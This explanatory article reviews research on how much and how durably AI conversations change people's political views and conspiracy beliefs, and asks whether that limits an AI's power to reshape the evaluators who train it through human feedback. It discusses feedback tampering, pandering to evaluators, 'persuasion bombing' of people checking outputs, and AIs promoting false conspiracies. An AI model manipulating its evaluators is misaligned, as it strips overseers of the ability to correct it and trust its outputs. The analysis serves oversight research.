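# How far and how long AI persuasion moves people, and whether that limits an AI's power to reshape its evaluators

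## Why might people be too hard to persuade for an AI to reshape its evaluators?

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems to change what people believe, prefer or do. Researchers study it mostly as a danger to elections and public debate, by having chatbots argue with volunteers about politics and measuring how far the volunteers' views move. It also matters for human control of AI. Developers train and correct chatbots partly by having people mark the better answers, then pushing the system toward answers of that kind. A system that could change those people's judgment might escape their correction.

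One reply to the worry that an AI could reshape its evaluators is that people are hard to persuade. Most attempts have small effects that fade, so an AI has little power over the people who judge it. This argument draws on solid research about political campaigns and on newer experiments with chatbots. It also has to connect persuasion's effect on opinions to its effect on training, and few people have examined that connection closely.

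### How human judgment trains a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into data collection, reward modelling and policy optimization, the "policy" being the model that writes the answers. In practice developers often go round more than once:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt.
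2. Evaluators, the people whose judgments train, grade or correct the system, compare the answers and pick the better one. Their recorded choices make up the feedback signal.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers evaluators will prefer.
4. An optimizer, here the training process that pushes up a measured score, adjusts the first model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores.
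5. Evaluators judge the new answers, and developers use these fresh judgments to correct the reward model's errors.

The reward model has to turn choices into numbers. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on RLHF, traces the standard way of doing this to a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Every answer has a score r, and the chance that an evaluator picks answer A over answer B is

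exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives A a chance of about 73%. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. The calculation doesn't include evaluators' reasons for their choices, so an approval counts the same whether the answer was correct or merely talked the evaluator into approving it.

The predicted score is therefore a proxy for the quality of an answer, which developers cannot measure directly. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes a worse guide once it becomes a target. Optimizing hard for the score raises it partly in ways that do not improve the answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists pandering to evaluators' biases as one such way, but leaves open how much of this pandering RLHF causes.

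Fresh judgments can correct errors of this kind. If the reward model overrates long-winded answers, evaluators who see many of them can mark them down, and the next reward model learns from those ratings. But this works only while the evaluators' standards stay the same. The optimizer may change the evaluators as well as the answers, in which case their fresh judgments carry the error forward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) calls the incentive to influence evaluators "feedback tampering" and notes that the point is not new. This can happen without any plan by the system, because if answers that sway evaluators earn higher scores, training makes such answers more common.

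### The optimistic argument

Written out, the reassuring reply has four premises:

1. Persuasion effects are small.
2. They fade.
3. They grow little as AI systems become more capable.
4. Corrupting human correction would take large and lasting changes in the evaluators.

If all four premises are true, an AI has little power to reshape its evaluators. Persuasion experiments can test the premises about size, fading and growth, but not premise 4, which is about how training and oversight respond when evaluators' judgments shift. Only premise 4 connects the persuasion data to the conclusion, and it is the least examined of the four.

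The four-premise form of the argument is a reconstruction. Someone may have stated it for evaluators, but the closest published arguments are about voters and politicians. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, considers society at large and argues that chatbots persuade well in experiments, but that getting someone's attention is hard and changing a view they already hold is harder. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, mentions that persuasion could threaten human control over AI, but argues that the strong results from studies have not shown up in elections or on social media. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives similar weight to the missing real-world effects and places current AI persuasion, broadly defined, somewhere between the median person and the median professional.

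The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* rejects the objection that people are hard to persuade of things they have incentives not to believe. Its example is a busy politician whose AI adviser has been right many times before. The politician has strong reasons to keep believing the adviser and may never notice which claim is false. An evaluator who relies on the system being evaluated for other work could be in a similar position, although the post does not discuss evaluators. An MIT Sloan article warns of a problem closer to evaluation, "persuasion bombing", in which a language model responds to a person checking its output with escalating rhetoric until they accept it.

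### How a persuasion experiment works

Most of the numbers in this debate come from one kind of experiment. Participants rate their agreement with a statement, such as "The government should build more nuclear power stations", from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them either to talk with an AI that argues for the statement or to join a control group that has a conversation about something unrelated. Everyone rates the statement again, and in some studies the researchers invite them back weeks later for a third rating.

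Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average before the conversations start, so any difference afterwards beyond chance comes from the persuasion. The control conversation accounts for anything that would have moved the ratings anyway, such as people reconsidering when they answer the same question again.

Suppose a persuaded group and a control group both start at an average of 50. Afterwards the persuaded group averages 60 and the control group 52. The persuasion effect is the difference between the groups, 8 percentage points (pp), not the persuaded group's 10-point rise. If individual answers have a standard deviation (SD, the usual measure of spread) of 25 points, the same effect is 8/25, or 0.32 SD. Researchers use SDs to compare studies with different rating scales. A month later the groups average 55 and 51. The effect is now 4 pp, so retention, the share of the immediate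 effect still present at follow-up, is 50%.

An average of 8 pp may mean that everyone moved by 8 points or that one person in ten moved by 80, so it is not the share of people who changed sides. In studies of voting, however, pp usually does refer to a share of people, so an effect of 1 pp means one more vote for every hundred voters contacted.

### What campaigns and advertisements achieve

In *Not Born Yesterday*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier (2020) argues that people are generally not gullible, and that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail because of "open vigilance", his term for the mental mechanisms we use to weigh what others tell us. His examples range from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns, according to the notice for a talk of his (UNE, *Not Born Yesterday*).

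This kind of vigilance is supposed to stop false or harmful information. It protects less well against a persuader with good evidence, which chatbots often seem to be. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, points out that they persuade the way people do, by citing facts and making arguments. An AI that picked only the true facts favouring its own answer might pass most of the checks Mercier has in mind.

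For premise 1 the strongest numbers come from American elections. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own. In a field experiment a real campaign sends its mail, calls or canvassers to a random part of the electorate, and researchers compare those voters with the rest. The existing experiments gave these averages:

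| Setting | Effect on candidate or ballot choice (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary elections | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

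An effect of 0.13 percentage points is about one voter in 800. The nine new experiments, which tested door-to-door conversations, also had an average effect of zero.

Kalla and Broockman explain the zero effect in general elections by noting that, by the last weeks, voters have heard both sides and every candidate has a party label, so one more conversation adds almost nothing. Ballot measures have no party label, and campaigns do move people on them. An evaluator comparing two answers on an unfamiliar subject also has no party to go by and may have heard nobody argue the other side. The ballot-measure effect of about 3 percentage points is therefore probably a better comparison for labelling work than the zero effect, though it is still small.

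Advertising experiments also find small effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned a new sample to watch either campaign advertisements or a placebo advertisement for car insurance. The campaign advertisements moved ratings of the candidates by 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or a little over 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100. They moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

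A small average effect can hide large effects that cancel out, if advertisements win over some viewers and repel others. Coppock and his co-authors looked for this across parties, battleground states, attack and promotional advertisements, and stages of the campaign, and found little sign of it. The largest weekly estimate was 0.43 points, according to the corrected figures in *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, but weekly samples of this size produce a few such values by chance. Coppock and his co-authors estimate that the true effects of different advertisements vary with an SD of about 0.07 points. An advertisement two SDs better than average would move ratings by roughly 0.19 points, or 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

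But they measured the effect of one extra advertisement in a race where hundreds of thousands had already aired, and they say they did not measure a whole campaign. Evaluators may read thousands of answers from the same system, and a single-exposure experiment does not show how the effects add up.

The campaigns that did better had usually experimented first. Kalla and Broockman's partner organization ran field trials early in the 2016 race to find out which voters responded, then concentrated on those voters, apparently with success in some states. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, an analysis of 617 advertisements that campaigns tested on more than 500,000 people, found small but meaningful differences in how well the advertisements worked. A campaign that tests a few dozen messages and keeps the best is doing by hand what an optimizer does automatically over a vast number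 of answers. The average effect of the messages campaigns happened to send may understate how persuasive the messages found by such a search can be.

### Fading and growth

The table also includes the older evidence for premise 2. Two of the studies behind it found clear effects from early contact that had faded by a later measurement. The effect of a television campaign on voters fell from 5.4 pp to −0.2 pp, and the effect of a set of mailers fell from 3.0 pp to −0.7 pp. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) describe an emerging consensus that such effects "dissipate rapidly over time". There are exceptions, including one from Broockman and Kalla themselves. HuffPost's *Traditional Campaign Tactics Are Basically A Waste Of Time, New Study Concludes* mentions their finding that door-to-door conversations about LGBTQ rights had large and lasting effects.

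Premise 3 has no such literature behind it, because studies of human campaigners can't show how persuasion changes across model generations. People have defended it with a guess about evolution. A commenter on the LessWrong post *slightly super persuasion will do* reasons that persuading others has long helped humans to reproduce, so the human mind must already be very good at it, and AI should surpass people in mathematics long before it surpasses them in persuasion. The same commenter had doubts, because language models were already arguing well. Those doubts look justified, since *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive in conversation than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. But the premise is about how much further the effects can grow, which this finding does not settle.

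### The step from opinions to training

Political scientists care so much about whether persuasion fades because an election is decided on one day, and a campaign that wins someone over in June but loses them by November has gained nothing. An evaluator, however, records a choice minutes after reading an answer, and that choice stays in the data even if the evaluator changes their mind the same evening. A later decision to rewrite the guidelines or withdraw the system is more like an election, so Premise 4 is easier to believe for those decisions than for labels.

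The size of a persuasive effect also matters differently in training. Suppose a persuasive manner raises an answer's chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 55%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model should score answers written in that manner about 0.2 higher. Even with a lead this small, optimization can reinforce the manner again and again, because it favors anything that reliably raises the score.

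Premise 4 may still be partly right. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) notes that a model usually cannot tailor its answers to the quirks of one paid annotator. Only tricks that work on average across the whole pool will be rewarded, unless the annotators chat with the model themselves and so reveal something about who they are. The feedback signal can also tolerate some corrupted labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had to deliberately corrupt between one-sixth and one-third of the labels to halve the reward signal, far more than a campaign-sized effect would flip. But the reward model's score on the usual accuracy check barely changed, so developers relying on that check could have missed the damage.

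Premise 4 also assumes that an evaluator's judgment changes only when the evaluator's mind does. In another of Wu's experiments, people chose between texts, Wu secretly swapped their choices, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that changes to the interface and to people's training shifted the preferences they expressed, even though the underlying reward stayed fixed. If an interface can change evaluators' feedback without persuading them, a limit on persuasion cannot be the only limit that matters.

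## How far does an AI conversation move political views, and what is left months later?

The optimistic argument begins with two premises that experiments can test directly: persuasion effects are small, and they fade. Recent evidence on AI weighs against the first. In a text conversation where the AI openly argues for a position, current systems can move people by more than ten points on a 100-point scale, whereas 2016 campaign advertisements moved candidate ratings by about one. The second premise has much stronger support. When researchers questioned the same people again five to ten months later, about six-sevenths of the AI's effect had disappeared.

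### AI against human persuaders

Both findings come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI systems with human experts and added a long follow-up. Its four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

Three of the experiments measured opinions. Participants rated one of ten British policy proposals before and after a typed conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. Their partner, who argued for the proposal, was either an AI or a human, and the researchers didn't tell them which. The AIs included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to persuade by giving information.

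The AI systems averaged 13.9 pp across the first two experiments. No human group came close, although the researchers went to some trouble to find people who might win:

| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Effect (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 3.3 to 6.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each (median); a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.4 to 8.5 |
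| 87 selected laypeople | Roughly the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.8 to 8.7 |
| 56 elite debaters | Semifinalists or better in major international competitions; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 6.8 to 9.7 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool built around the AI | 9.7 | 7.7 to 11.8 |

The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best. The top scorer in each group except the random laypeople won £1,000. The canvassers took part only in the third of the three opinion experiments, where the AI led them by 5.9 percentage points.

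Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, in case a few were far more persuasive than their group's average. None of the 318 estimates reached the AI average. The highest was 9.9 percentage points, for a coached debater.

Over two four-hour coaching sessions, the debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterward, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

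The most striking result for a critic of the optimistic argument is that 48% of people who initially opposed the proposal supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human persuader. The 48% probably overstates how many people changed their minds deeply, because someone who starts just on the opposing side can cross over by moving a few points, and a few people would have crossed after any conversation. But the human persuaders also talked with people like that, so such people don't explain the AI's lead of 16.5 percentage points.

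### Speed and the number of claims

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to reply. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers tested whether these differences explained the AI's lead by asking one version of the AI for shorter messages and delaying its replies by an average of 92 seconds. They adjusted the target length each day until the AI's average roughly matched the debaters'.

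The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 pp without the limits to 0.0 pp with them (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). People talked with the slowed AI for as many turns as with the unrestricted one, so shorter conversations did not cause the drop. Because the researchers imposed the length limit and the delay together, the experiment cannot separate the effect of shorter messages from the effect of longer waits.

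Other evidence suggests that the persuasive effect comes from the messages, particularly from how many factual claims they contain. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and a slowed one about 12. Participants rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed talking to it fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

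Thirteen averages are a small sample, and the groups differed in more than the number of claims. It is also unclear why more claims would be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The last possibility would be the most worrying for oversight, because an AI could then win approval without a single good argument.

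The accuracy of the claims seems to have mattered little. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims (75% of the variation against 89%). Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. This fits poorly with Mercier's idea of open vigilance, but many of these participants had little basis for judging a claim because they could not easily have checked it during a 14-minute chat.

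Labelling work normally has nothing like the human speed limit. An evaluator comparing two answers sees both at full length and can't slow down the system that wrote them. A developer could cap the length of answers, but that would make some of them worse, since many questions need a long reply.

### Elections, ballot measures and other experiments

Effects on the choice between two well-known politicians are smaller. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Participants named an issue that mattered to them (or, for half of the Americans, a personal quality) and discussed it with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, the conversation took about eight minutes. Before and after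 it, participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for one candidate) to 100 (strongly for the other).

Afterwards, people who had talked to AIs supporting opposing candidates differed by 2.9 points in the United States (95% interval 2.0 to 3.7), 10.0 points in Canada (7.5 to 12.6) and 9.9 points in Poland (6.7 to 13.2). These figures are not comparable with the 13.9 points above, because each is the gap between two groups moved in opposite directions. The movement in any one direction was about half as large. In Canada and Poland, each AI moved people 4.6 to 5.2 points toward its candidate from where they had started. If the two American AIs were equally persuasive, each moved people about 1.4 points, which is hardly more than a television advertisement does.

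The conversations also changed how people said they would vote. Canadians who had talked to the AI supporting Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for his party than those who had talked to the AI supporting his opponent.

The AIs in these experiments also persuaded people less when Lin and colleagues told them to avoid facts and evidence. The gap between the two groups was 5.9 points smaller in Canada and 7.7 points smaller in Poland.

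Their largest effects came from a fourth experiment, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic substances. Among 193 people without an extreme view, those who had talked to an AI arguing for a yes vote ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who had talked to one arguing for no. Among 99 strong opponents, an AI arguing for yes raised support by 14.8 points compared with a control conversation. Both samples are small, and the interval for the strong opponents runs from 6.0 to 23.7 points. Still, Kalla and Broockman found the same pattern in human campaigns, which moved people more on ballot measures than in general elections.

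Some experiments on policy questions find smaller effects. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes one in which a chatbot presented the same opposing arguments in several styles and moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 pp. Some of the strongest available models achieve the 13.9 pp effect when researchers tell them to use the best known method on issues where views have room to move, so that figure is a better guide to what AI can do than to what a typical chatbot does.

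*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found that AI and human persuaders were about equally persuasive. It pooled 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants, and the difference between the two was 0.02 SD, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. This does not mean that AI persuasion has no effect, because the comparison was with human persuaders, not a control group. If both had moved people by 10 points, the difference would still have been close to zero.

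The evidence in the meta-analysis is also old for this field. The search for studies ended in May 2025, the models range from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of the 12 estimates come from single messages rather than conversations. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed model, format and subject together, single messages did worse than conversations by 0.49 SD. They warn that 12 estimates are too few for such an analysis, so the individual results deserve little weight. Still, newer models and longer conversations are the most likely reasons why their average shows a draw and the 2026 experiments show a clear win for AI.

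### What is left months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back. In the three opinion experiments, 2,782 people, roughly two-thirds of those who had taken part, rated the same proposals again. The conversation had taken place about ten months earlier for most of them, and about five months earlier for those from the canvasser experiment.

| | Immediately (pp) | At follow-up (pp) | 95% interval at follow-up | Retention |
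|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |

(The immediate effects differ slightly from those given earlier because they cover only the conversations with a follow-up.)

These results are the strongest evidence for the optimist's view. A conversation that initially moved people by 13 points had an effect of 2 points months later, about as large as the immediate effect of a political advertisement. Most of the opponents the AI won over have probably returned to their earlier views, since the average would be larger if many had stayed persuaded.

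The table also gives the critic some support. The AI's remaining effect is small but distinguishable from zero, and it is still 1.5 pp larger than the human persuaders' (0.5 to 2.4). Hackenburg and colleagues had thought that the AI's effect might fade faster, because its long, quick messages may leave people less chance to think of objections, and opinions adopted without much thought tend not to last. The follow-up gives no sign of this, but its estimates are too uncertain to show that AI persuasion lasts longer. Judging by the interval alone, the AI's true retention could be anywhere from about 3% to 25%, and the human persuaders' could also be as high as 25%.

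The follow-up has two other weaknesses. The researchers did not preregister it, meaning they had not committed in advance to the questions and analysis. They also took only one later measurement per person, so the follow-up can't show whether the effect vanished within a week or faded slowly over the year. The timing matters for oversight because a developer that reviews its guidelines every month would want to know how much of the effect is left after a month.

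Most of the evidence for that interval comes from Lin and colleagues, who questioned their American participants again more than a month after the conversation. About 84% replied. The researchers estimated retention in two ways, and the estimates differ.

Their main method looks at individuals. Call a person's answer before the conversation t0, the answer straight afterwards t1 and the answer a month later t2. They fitted the equation

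t2 − t0 = b0 + b1(t1 − t0) + b2·t0

in which b1 is the share of a person's immediate change that is still there a month later. If nothing had faded it would be 1, and if everything had faded it would be 0. For candidate preference it came out at 0.34, or about a third.

The other method compares the two randomly assigned groups again at the later date. By then, the difference between them had shrunk to 26% of its original size, which was less than one point on the 100-point scale and too small to distinguish from zero.

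Lin and colleagues prefer the equation because it can detect smaller amounts of retention, and they support the choice with simulated data. But in those simulations, the treatment caused every immediate change. Real people also change their answers for other reasons, such as thinking an issue over while writing about it, and if they stick to the new answer, the equation counts this as lasting persuasion. Comparing the two groups avoids the problem because it relies only on random assignment. It is safer to conclude that about a quarter of the effect may have survived the month, and possibly none of it.

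The results for vote choice are too uneven to show whether the effect lasts. A month later, people who had talked to the AI supporting Kamala Harris were still 3.0 pp more likely to say they would vote for her than those in the other group, about the same as on the day of the conversation. The corresponding effect on votes for Donald Trump had fallen from 2.2 pp to zero. There is no obvious reason for one effect to last completely and the other to disappear, so the difference is probably due to chance.

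### Doubt is easier to produce than conviction

Ratings of agreement don't capture changes in how sure people are. In *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, Sevi and Mekik had GPT-4 hold three-round conversations with participants about topics such as housing, immigration and the economy. The model was randomly assigned to reinforce the participant's view, challenge it or stay neutral. Challenges lowered people's confidence in their beliefs by about 4 percentage points on average. The drop was still there when the researchers asked again 10 to 21 days later, and 1,293 people answered both times.

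Trying to reinforce people's views had much less effect. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, which appears to report the same experiment with its full sample of 1,968, found no evidence that the AI could make people more confident. This may be because people who already feel sure have little room to become surer. Similarly, in the American election experiment, the AIs changed preferences mostly among supporters of the other candidate.

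This should reassure an optimist who fears that an AI could turn evaluators into committed believers in whatever it is trying to get approved. But an AI would not need committed believers to escape correction. An evaluator who spots an error and then starts to doubt it is an error may let the answer pass, or mark the two answers as equal. The 4-point loss is modest and was measured only up to three weeks, but GPT-4 is much older than the models in the 2026 contest.

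### Persuading people to act

The fourth experiment in the 2026 contest measured behaviour instead of opinions. Participants talked for about ten minutes with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected money for Save the Children for seven years. The researchers told Claude to explain in concrete terms what donations achieve. Participants then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

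On average, people who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than a control group, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more. The sum is small, and giving away part of an unexpected pound is easier than giving up one's own money, but the donations show that the effects are not just people giving agreeable answers to please the researchers.

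About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this second decision. That is as reassuring about lasting influence as the fading opinions are. But the charity kept the money from the first session. An evaluator's label is more like the first donation than the second, because it stays in the data even if the evaluator later changes their mind.

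### Paid volunteers and paid evaluators

All the participants in the contest were volunteers from Prolific, a website where people earn money by taking part in studies. They received about £12 an hour, and many came back for several sessions. Few voters will spend 14 minutes letting a chatbot argue with them about a policy, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that their conditions are "demanding to reproduce outside a paid-survey context".

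This is a strong reason to expect much smaller effects in elections. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that, even with AI in wide use, most people will still consume little political news and lasting changes in public opinion will still be hard to produce on a large scale. The fading in the 2026 follow-up fits that prediction well.

The same limitation matters much less for evaluators, who, like the participants in the experiments, are paid to read AI text on a screen attentively. In this respect the experiments resemble labelling work more than they resemble politics. Unlike the participants, though, evaluators have written guidelines, some are experts in what they judge, and the answers they read aren't usually written to change their opinions.

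They also go on reading for weeks or months. Participants in the contest could return, but each session within an experiment covered a different proposal, so we can't infer much from the results about an AI that returns to the same subject repeatedly. The 1.9 pp is what remained after people had, in most cases, a single conversation about the issue. Nobody has yet measured what would remain after fifty conversations about it.

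## Why do some changes of belief last while others fade?

Most of the political opinions that AI shifted in the 2026 contest had shifted back by the follow-up. Changes in belief about conspiracy theories have lasted longer. In the best-known experiment, people who grew less sure of a conspiracy theory while talking with an AI were just as doubtful two months later. Anyone who expects fading to limit an AI's power over its evaluators needs to know which changes last, because a lasting change could distort slow decisions about guidelines and retraining as well as the labels evaluators give.

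### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Those who rated it at 50 or above then talked with the AI for about eight minutes. For a randomly chosen 60% of them, the AI received the person's reasons and argued against the theory. The others discussed a neutral topic with it. Both groups then rated the statement again.

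Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the first group than in the second (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7). About 27% of the first group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the second. In a second experiment, which used less leading questions about conspiracy theories, the effect was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7).

Costello and colleagues questioned people from the first experiment again after 10 days and two months. At two months, average belief was almost exactly the same as just after the conversation. The interval for the change runs from −2.2 to 2.3 points, so about 86% of the effect had survived even at the unfavourable end.

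The statement that people rated often included their own evidence, so a lower rating might have meant only that they had given up that evidence while still believing the theory. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) left the personal evidence out of the statement for some participants. Belief still fell by 13.3 points among them, so people seem to have doubted the theory itself. It fell by 10.9 points among people who rated the usual kind of statement, a difference that could easily be chance.

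The 2024 study also had errors in its data, and the journal that published it, *Science*, issued a formal warning to readers in 2026. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a merging error added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected archive that Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted in September 2026 covers 2,044 believers with complete answers. It again shows that belief fell by about 20% and that the reduction lasted two months, although the exact figures above come from the original article and may change slightly. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* adds that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two experiments.

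Other trials support the immediate effect more than its durability. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election, in which the firmest believers changed most. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* describes a trial with 1,224 American adults who endorsed such a theory. Arguing with Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered their belief substantially compared with two control groups. ADL, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, supported the trial and calls the reduction durable.

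The results are weaker for new conspiracy theories. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments, each within days of an attack: the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Investigators had released few facts, especially about the first gunman. Even so, the AI lowered belief by about 7 points each time and did better than a list of the known facts.

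The follow-ups, one to two months later, asked about other conspiracy theories, so they measured whether doubt had spread and not whether the original change had lasted. The results were mixed:

- After a second attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked with the AI about the first had about half the odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden.
- After a mass shooting at a church in Michigan, people who had talked with the AI about Kirk were no less likely than others to suspect a conspiracy (a difference of −0.5 points, with an interval from −3.3 to 2.4).
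- The same people scored 3.3 points lower on belief in popular conspiracy theories in general, but this shrank to 2.3 points, and was no longer distinguishable from zero, once the researchers adjusted for who had come back.

Using the equation that Lin and colleagues applied to the American election, Costello and colleagues also estimated that 12% of each person's change of mind about Kirk carried over to the church shooting and 19% to other popular theories. They treat these figures as only suggestive.

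### Raising belief instead of lowering it

In most of these trials the AI argued for something true, but an AI trying to undermine its own correction might argue for something false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it.

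In the first of their four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. Big changes were rarer when the AI argued for the theory. In the first experiment, 7% of those participants moved at least 40 points toward the AI's position, compared with 16% when it argued against.

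Instructing the AI to use only accurate claims cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points and left the fall at 11.0. In about 15% of the conversations where the AI was supposed to promote the theory, it failed to do so and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. When it did promote the theory, it could still mislead people by choosing true facts that suggested a wrong conclusion.

Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points, but GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points.

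Before participants left, a second AI explained to those the first AI had misled what had happened, and rebutted the first AI's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. A false belief that an AI has just created is therefore easy to reverse under good conditions, but the conditions here were unusually good. The correction came within minutes, the second AI could see every false claim the first had made, and participants were told outright that the first had deceived them. People correcting an AI's influence on evaluators would seldom have all three advantages.

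Costello and colleagues corrected the beliefs immediately, as ethics required, so their experiments cannot show how long people would have held them without the correction. The two-month result is about people losing a false belief, and there is no matching result for people acquiring one.

### Other attitudes and human persuaders

Outside conspiracy theories, the longest study with repeated measurements is a University of Waterloo master's thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025). Sheen had GPT-3.5 argue for controversial policies, including a legal market in kidneys, and measured attitudes immediately afterwards and at one, seven and 18 weeks. The AI used four kinds of argument: appeals to consequences, moral duties and emotion, and stories. All four worked at first, and most of the changes remained after a week. At seven weeks only the stories still had a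 detectable effect, but at 18 weeks there was a detectable effect across all participants combined.

That odd-looking sequence probably reflects the size of the groups, since a small remaining effect that is detectable in the whole sample may not be detectable in a quarter of it. The thesis also found no sign that the type of argument changed how persuasive the AI was, so the effects of stories may not last any longer than those of other arguments.

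Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, tried to change a disposition instead of an opinion. Intellectual humility is the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong, and psychologists usually treat it as stable. An AI took half of 400 participants through what humility means, then had them apply it to examples and come up with examples from their own lives. Their scores rose 0.19 points more than a control group's on a seven-point scale (0.46 SD), and the difference was the same 14 days later.

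This result is less conclusive than it sounds, because the interval for the amount of fading over two weeks includes everything from zero to 0.09 points, or about half of the effect.

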